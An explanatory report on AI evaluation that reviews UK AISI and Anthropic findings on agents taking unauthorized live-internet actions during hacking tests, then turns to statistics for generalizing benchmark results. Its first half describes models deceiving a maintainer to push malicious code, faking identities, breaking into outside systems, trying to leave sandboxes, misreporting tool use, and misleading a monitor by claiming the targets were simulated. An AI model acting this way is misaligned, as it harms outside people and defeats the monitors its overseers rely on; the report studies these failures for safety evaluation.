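UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

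Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The incidents involved Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model, in seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

| Condition | UK AISI's tests | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
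| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake, although the prompts told the models they had none |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| Limits in the prompt | No specific rule against using the internet to reach outsiders or deceive them | No list of permitted targets |
| Task | Hard, and some faulty prompts made it seem to have no permitted solution | The target became unreachable in two of the incidents |

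Some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) argues that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour. They favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, which gives rare behaviour more chances to appear.

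Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so runs are a better basis for comparing models than actions. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. Those five averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 20% of runs has a 13% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

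### Replaying the scenario with different evidence

During the incidents, Mythos 5 often wrote that the people and systems it was attacking were part of a simulation. If this was an honest mistake, clearer evidence that the targets were real should have stopped the attacks. Both organizations tested this by replaying the incidents from partway through. Another model generated made-up results for the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

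*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replays at UK AISI. In a long task, software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

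With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparation as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Anthropic found the same gap between what the model said and what it did in its own Mythos 5 incident. The incident was replayed from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from carrying out its original plan, and in 22%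 of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A model's answers to questions therefore poorly predict what it will do in a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is meant to make it act as intended and respect limits, may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The gap between chatbots and agents is similar, but here the same model gave the good answer and took the bad action in the same situation.

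Opus 4.7 did much the same thing for a different reason. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Anthropic's edits show what made a difference:

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
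| Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the actions that remained after the notice only read information. Clearly stating which systems an agent may touch would probably prevent this failure in products that use Opus 4.7, but it would be less reliable with Mythos 5. A reminder to stay in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in 40% when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder.

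Given that result, the replays probably overstate how often the model would choose a harmful course from a fresh start, because they began after it had already chosen one. Mythos 5 could continue an attack 100% of the time and still begin one in only 21% of runs.

Evaluators can also generalize wrongly from good behaviour. The unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten steps from that moment, the model backed away in only 5.5% of the replays. An evaluator who had seen only the original run would have mistaken an unusual outcome for normal behaviour.

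### Other models and other scenarios

To find out whether the failure was limited to one model or one exercise, both organizations built new simulated tests. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 hacking scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran each model 150 times on exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In a third test, Anthropic gave models software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

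| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
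| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested | Not tested |

Mythos 5 was the worst model in both hacking tests, so this result doesn't depend on who built the test. Sonnet 4.6 failed to stay in the sandbox at a higher rate than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in its summary as the worst across all its replications.

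Anthropic's hacking test poorly predicted UK AISI's results for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's test gave rates of roughly 30%, while UK AISI's gave 1% or less. The gap is partly due to differences in what each test counts. In UK AISI's test, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, which Anthropic would have counted, but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and it warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

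GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than it looks because its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles as grounds for not attacking. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model that reasoned the same way as GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles and attack. The rate did rise in the two later OpenAI models, to 7% and then 32%.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

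Simulated tests can show that a failure can occur in other settings, but not how often it already has. To look for real cases, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts that involved internet access, so the fourth incident wasn't found until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

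The search is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's own testing and training. However, dividing four by 481 million would badly understate the risk, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model without it can't attack a real company. A better estimate would divide by the number of runs in which an agent had open internet access, a task it couldn't complete by permitted means, and no filter to stop it, but Anthropic doesn't have that count.

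The transcripts also came mainly from Anthropic's internal work, including its red team, non-cyber tests, training environments and logs of subordinate agents. They weren't a sample of customers' sessions, so the search can't show whether the failure occurs in ordinary use. UK AISI has also scanned around 40,000 of its own past test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

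### The dispute over ordinary use

Anthropic believes these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In its August risk report, it had also given a low rating to the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

The sandbox test is some evidence that the failure doesn't depend on the task being a cyberattack. Its tasks came from software engineering, data engineering, machine learning and system administration, and Mythos 5 still tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. Like the hacking exercises, these tasks had no permitted solution. Ordinary users also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as when a server is down or a password has expired. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often the conditions that led to the harmful actions arise in deployment.

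Models can also run without safeguards in real use. UK AISI notes that companies don't offer leading models to the public in the configuration it tested, which lacked safeguards. But selected partners use Mythos 5 for defensive security work, and Anthropic confirms that it runs without cyber safeguards for them. These partners' work may resemble UK AISI's test more closely than a typical customer's session does.

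Anthropic's pre-release tests had predicted the kind of misalignment but not how severe it could become. They had found milder cases of the same two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the setting was real.

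Järviniemi and colleagues urge evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. Models have also claimed that real people were simulated, and OpenAI has reported similar statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will reason this way only in simulations.

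Anthropic is more cautious about such results. In its hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. If messages in a test read as though a language model wrote them, a model has good reason to conclude that the environment is fake, and its behaviour is less worrying.

The behaviour matters more if the evidence the model relied on would also be present in real use. When UK AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign of simulation. Many human developers have such files, so a model that reasons this way will misjudge real people too. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments of this sort than any other model compared, and all of them supported the conclusion that let it continue its task.

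### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes, or says, that it is in a test. It can make the test overstate the danger, because a model that thinks the people around it are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. It can also make the test understate the danger, because a model that suspects evaluators are checking its alignment may behave better than it would elsewhere.

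Both problems appeared in UK AISI's 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. The attacks still went beyond the limits of its assigned task. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified that purpose 45% of the time. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often.

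These figures come from what models wrote in their reasoning, which may leave out part of what influenced them. A model that rarely said it was being tested may therefore still have recognized the test.

An experiment at OpenAI suggests that a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in production (real use). All six did worse in the tests, which made them look less safe than they were. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they know someone is checking.

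Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and production. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in a customer's project.

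The experiment covers one type of decision, and its comparison depends on how closely the production cases matched the tests, so it doesn't show that safety tests in general exaggerate failures. Tests could also understate failures if the agent correctly guesses that they are about safety.

### Why newer models did better

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in almost every comparison. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested.

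Anthropic has direct evidence that training matters. Some of its training environments give a model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. The difference looked negligible in the tests at the time, but it may have contributed to a severe failure elsewhere.

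A later experiment started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training. Anthropic scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. A version trained from the same checkpoint with more of the alignment environments averaged about 2.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1.7 and 1.6 on a similar test.

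Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn training rewards without doing the intended task, makes models more willing to cross boundaries. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed environments that allowed reward hacking. In a simulation modelled on an incident involving OpenAI's models, that version carried out an attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Developers whose training environments have similar flaws therefore have a particular reason to test for this failure.

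Järviniemi and colleagues accept that the newer Claude models took fewer harmful actions, but say they can't confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. The newer models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, and this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Hsu and Arnesen's results make it more plausible that suspicion explains the decline, since they show that a model's belief about a test's purpose can change its behaviour.

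Training and awareness of being tested could both have contributed, and Anthropic's experiment doesn't fully separate them. The additional training might have taught the model to recognize impossible tasks as tests, which would improve its score without changing what it does for customers. An evaluator could check this by telling both versions the same false purpose for a test. If they still behaved differently, awareness of the real purpose probably wouldn't be the reason.

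### Which safeguards would have blocked the incidents

Even if a tendency carries over from tests to products, a product's safeguards may stop it from causing harm. Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on the transcripts of three of its four incidents, leaving out the one involving the early version of Opus 4.6.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
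| Claude Code's automatic approval mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |

The cyber classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. An agent that misbehaved during an ordinary coding task would not give them that early signal, so Anthropic also ran the classifiers on the models' actions alone. The classifiers, which need only a single flag to end a session, flagged over 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the public internet.

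Claude Code's automatic mode would probably have prevented harm in two of the three incidents. The mode denied few of the research model's actions, possibly because they looked like normal steps in a capture-the-flag exercise, which its instructions allow. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action in a different way. The mode blocked those attempts too in a limited number of replays, but scoring a fixed transcript can't fully predict how an agent will adapt to being blocked.

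The monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the most worrying result, because the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no harm was occurring. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the model's messages and actions, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But the research model's reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't described the harm. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by hiding all reasoning from the monitor.

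Anthropic says that new monitors, built after the incidents to stop agents from escaping test environments, reliably catch these behaviours. That is weaker evidence about future failures than the result for the cyber classifiers, which existed before the incidents and had a different purpose.

### Predicting behaviour from real traffic

Evaluators can avoid some of the differences between tests and real use by basing tests on real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists one such method, deployment simulation, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. In September 2026, OpenAI used simulations based on employees' sessions with its coding agent, Codex, to forecast misaligned behaviour in GPT-6.1 Sol.

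As in the test of delusional conversations, the evaluator has a new model continue recorded sessions. The request, the files and the earlier mistakes are real, so the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. If the sessions are a random sample from a group of users, the failure rate also estimates how often the failure would occur in that group, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can't do.

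A developer can check such a forecast after release. If the simulation predicts 20 failures per 100,000 sessions and monitoring later finds 30, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. This check depends on accurate monitoring, however. If a model's excuses lead the monitor to label failures as acceptable, it would miss those failures in both the simulation and real use, and the two rates could agree closely while both were far too low.

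Replaying sessions can also miss rare failures. If a severe failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, replaying 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. In a product with a million sessions a day, the same failure would occur about ten times daily. Developers therefore also need artificial tests that concentrate on dangerous conditions, such as an impossible task combined with broad access, even though those tests overstate how often failures occur.

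Recorded traffic also reflects past users and past models. A new model may attract people with different tasks. It may also take an action the old model never took, and the evaluator then has to invent the result because the recording doesn't contain one. Employees' coding sessions may be a poor guide to how customers use the same agent.

Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between behaviour in tests and in production. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, an AI research organization, would work inside OpenAI to assess how well its internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

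## How far a result should change belief about another context

Evaluators can use a rule from probability theory to work out how much a result from one product should change their belief about another. Applying the rule shows which facts they need to find out first.

### A failure in a related product

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its product, B, has a certain weakness. It then learns that red teamers found the weakness in a related product, A. All the numbers in this example are invented. The finding is evidence about B only if it was more probable in a world where B has the weakness than in one where B doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If red teamers would break A 60% of the time when B has the weakness and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

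odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.75, which converts back to a chance of 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

If A is poorly defended, red teamers will probably break it whether or not B is vulnerable. If the probability of breaking A is 60% when B is vulnerable and 50% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a successful attack on A raises the chance that B is vulnerable only from 20% to 23%. This is why a successful attack on a weak model such as Qwen3 VL gave Anthropic so little evidence about Claude Opus 4.5.

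Past results from the same two products can supply the ratio. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 50% of the prompts that worked in B had also worked in A, compared with 6.5% of those that failed in B. If a prompt works in A, the likelihood ratio is 7.7 and the chance that it works in B rises from 8% to 40%. If it fails in A, the ratio is 0.53 and the chance falls to 4.4%.

Several findings can be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Suppose a third product, C, has the same failure, also with a ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 again would raise the company's estimate from 43% to 69%. But if A and C run on the same model and the failure comes from that model, C was almost certain to fail once A had, so the estimate should stay close to 43%.

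The company can also attack B directly. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success if B has the weakness. Then 50 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, if B has the weakness, and would be certain to fail if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.077, which reduces the chance that B has the weakness from 43% to about 5%. Starting from 23%, the same test would reduce it to about 2%. After a test like this, the company's earlier view of how closely A and B are related makes little difference.

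That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 5% success rate. If each attempt would succeed only 1% of the time, 50 failed attempts leave a 31% chance that B has the weakness. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, which means running the same attacks on a model known to have the weakness and measuring how often they work. The measured rate will still be too high for B if B recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

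The 50 attempts must also be independent. A tester who adapts each prompt to the previous reply has carried out one trial, however many prompts it took. One such trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones, so if it fails, the likelihood ratio for high risk over acceptable is 1/9. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to give equally strong evidence that a harm occurs once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of which kind was tested, despite the high success rate.

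The acceptable chance of a weakness at release depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should release only when the odds of the weakness are at most 1/L. In the invented example, the odds fall to that level after 40 failed attempts if L is 10, and after 85 if L is 100.

### What a clean result rules out

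A benchmark usually has to distinguish between two failure rates and not between a weakness and none. Kaur works out the likelihood ratio for a clean result on n independent prompts. If p₁ is the higher failure rate and p₀ the lower one, then

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model's failure rate on such requests is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A result with no failures on all 520 prompts is 0.073 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it reduces the chance that the higher rate is correct from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%.

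Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For common failures, a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure would favour the lower of the two rates being compared. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, one observed failure is more informative than a clean result.

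Doctors have long faced the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple formula known as the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is over 30. The 3 comes from finding the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

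(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 520 clean answers, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. Rates well below that remain possible, and some would be serious in a product with millions of users. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts, for example, has a 59% chance of passing all 520. The table gives Kaur's figures for this and other cases.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
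|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A suite would need about 3,000 to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts.

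Some statisticians object to relying on the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an upper limit chosen for caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation, and that it is better to use everything already known. Suppose a company's experience with similar models is equivalent to seeing 2 failures in 10,000 prompts. Adding 520 clean answers gives an estimate of 2 in 10,520, or 0.019%, which is a thirtieth of the 0.57% upper limit from the rule of three. A company that used 0.57% as its estimate for every product would badly misjudge where to spend its testing budget. However, the prior information comes from other models and may not apply to this one.

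### Related prompts

These calculations assume that every prompt is an independent trial. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula is

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the average number of prompts in a related group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for complete agreement. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. The rule of three would then give a limit of about 2% instead of 0.57%. This is only a rough correction, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

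Repeated answers to the same prompt cause the same problem. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. Responses to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.258), so the 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their answers as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

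Evaluators can correct for this in several ways. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences for data that come in groups. It counts a group as one observation if the results within it agree perfectly, and counts every prompt if they are unrelated. The evaluator has to know which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) removes this requirement by automatically grouping prompts with similar meanings, and allows for uncertainty about the number of groups.

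Published reports don't always include enough information to make a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users receive individual responses, so that number would help predict how often they see a harmful one.

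### From test prompts to real traffic

Even a million independent test prompts, all answered safely, can't put an upper limit on a product's failure rate unless we assume something about how the prompts relate to the product's use. Kaur proves this with an extreme case. Suppose a model fails on every request of a certain kind. If that kind makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the product's traffic, the model will probably pass the test and fail nearly every user. An English benchmark and a product used mainly in Yoruba could come close to this.

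Kaur tested how far benchmarks differ from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and a neural network's representation of its meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other and about 0.06 with the real messages.

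The gap shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but their designers never meant them to. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, though Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Real messages also cover so many subjects that their average similarity to almost any narrow set of prompts would be low. Prompts with different wording may still have similar failure rates, so the comparison gives a reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't measure how wrong it is.

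OpenAI has measured this more directly for its own products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether failure rates in deployment simulation match those after release for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in all. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, then used the same automated judges to measure the rates in real conversations after release.

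Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast of no change from the previous model would also do well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that no-change forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and wasn't more accurate overall. It was more useful when rates did change, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

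The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users and from the older model's users. Switching between the two sets changed no category's rate by more than about 2.5 times. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. A company that collects realistic prompts but runs them without the product's real tools may therefore remove only the smaller source of error.

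Old public conversations also produced fairly good forecasts. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. An outside evaluator could use such data to estimate which failures are common in a chatbot. But WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' models. The study excluded business customers, the API and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't apply to them.

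### A different mix of users

Sometimes the product stays the same and only the mix of people using it changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot fails on 2% of English messages and 6% of Swahili ones. If 90% of its messages are in English, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6%, or 2.4%. In a new market where 40% of messages are in English and 60% in Swahili, the same calculation gives 4.4%. In general,

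new rate = sum over groups of (old failure rate in the group × the group's share of new use)

Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for over a century. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when it is valid, as part of a theory of "transportability". In the paper's example, researchers run an experiment in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older. They can weight the effect for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, provided that people of the same age would respond the same way in both cities.

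The general condition is that people in the same group who receive the same treatment must have the same chance of each outcome, whichever city they live in. For the chatbot, an English message must be exactly as likely to cause a failure in the new market as in the old one, and the same must hold for Swahili messages.

The condition can fail when the groups are merely correlated with what causes the failures. Suppose the chatbot fails on 11% of medical messages and 1% of all others, regardless of language. In the old market, 10% of English messages and 50% of Swahili messages are medical, which produces the failure rates of 2% and 6%. If only 10% of messages in each language are medical in the new market, the true failure rate there is 2%, and the forecast of 4.4% is more than twice that.

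Nobody could detect this mistake from the old failure rates by language, because those rates would be the same whether language or subject caused the failures. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with a version of their example in which researchers record language skills instead of age. They conclude that the correct formula depends on why the two populations differ, which researchers can't learn from statistics alone. They therefore draw a diagram of causes and mark each place where the populations might differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining whether any valid formula exists, if the diagram is correct.

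The company can check the condition for the chatbot with a small test in the new market. Among 400 Swahili messages from that market, it should expect about 24 failures if the old rate of 6% still applies and about 8 if the rate is 2%.

Some changes call for a different formula or rule out reweighting altogether:

- **The model affects the groups.** An evaluator might group conversations by length because long ones are riskier. But a more engaging model could make conversations longer, so the shares have to come from use of the new model.
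- **A group is missing from the test.** If 5% of messages are in a language that nobody tested, their failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the example, the overall rate could then be anywhere from 4.2% to 9.2%.
- **The wrapper changes.** A new scaffold or filter can change the failure rate within every group, and the old rates no longer apply.

### A context nobody has tested

Reweighting needs a list of groups and a failure rate for each. Often an evaluator instead has results from several products and wants to predict the failure rate in another similar product, without knowing what makes some riskier than others. Medical researchers face this problem when they combine trials from different hospitals to predict a treatment's effect at a new hospital.

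They usually assume that the true effects vary around an average according to a bell curve. For failure rates, log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are convenient because every possible value converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the log-odds of failure average −3 across products, which corresponds to a rate of 4.7%, and have a standard deviation of 1 between products. The log-odds for the next product then have a 95% chance of lying within 1.96 of −3, which corresponds to a failure rate between about 0.7% and 26%.

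This range is called a prediction interval. Evaluators more often report a confidence interval for the average, which can be much narrower. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, eight real trials had closely matching results and 80 invented trials had widely varying results, but the average and its confidence interval were identical for both sets. A doctor choosing a treatment for a new hospital would need to know whether the results agreed closely or varied widely.

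The next table shows the difference for the invented products, assuming that the evaluator has measured each product's failure rate almost perfectly and knows the standard deviation between products.

| Products tested | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for the next product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 28% |
| 100 | 3.9% to 5.7% | 0.7% to 26% |
| Unlimited | 4.7% | 0.7% to 26% |

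More prompts in the old products make even less difference. With 10 products, the upper end of the prediction interval is 28.2% with 200 prompts in each and 28.0% with 20,000. The extra prompts measure the old products more precisely, but the products' true failure rates differ, and no amount of testing in the old ones shows what the next one's rate will be. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviation, and an estimate from a handful of products can be badly wrong. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a study of how well such intervals perform, recommends caution when studies are few and vary a lot.

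Finding out why products differ narrows the interval. If knowing whether a product uses tools reduced the standard deviation of the log-odds from 1 to 0.5, the interval for a product whose expected log-odds are still −3 would shrink to between 1.8% and 12%.

Testing the new product directly helps more, and the old results remain useful when the test is small. Higgins and colleagues describe an estimate that averages a study's own result with the overall mean, giving the mean a weight of

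λ = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ² is the variance due to chance in the new result and τ² is the variance between studies. Suppose the new product fails on 2 of 20 prompts. On the log-odds scale, λ is about 0.36, and the combined estimate is 7.7% instead of 10%. If it fails on 20 of 200, λ drops to 0.05 and the estimate is 9.6%. The evaluator should therefore rely on other products mainly until there are a few hundred prompts' worth of results from the new one.

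All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect the new product to be riskier or safer than the ones already tested. That assumption fails if the tested products were ten customer-service chatbots and the new one is an agent that can make payments. Evaluators can sometimes meet the condition by adjusting for the known difference, but only if some of the tested products were also agents.

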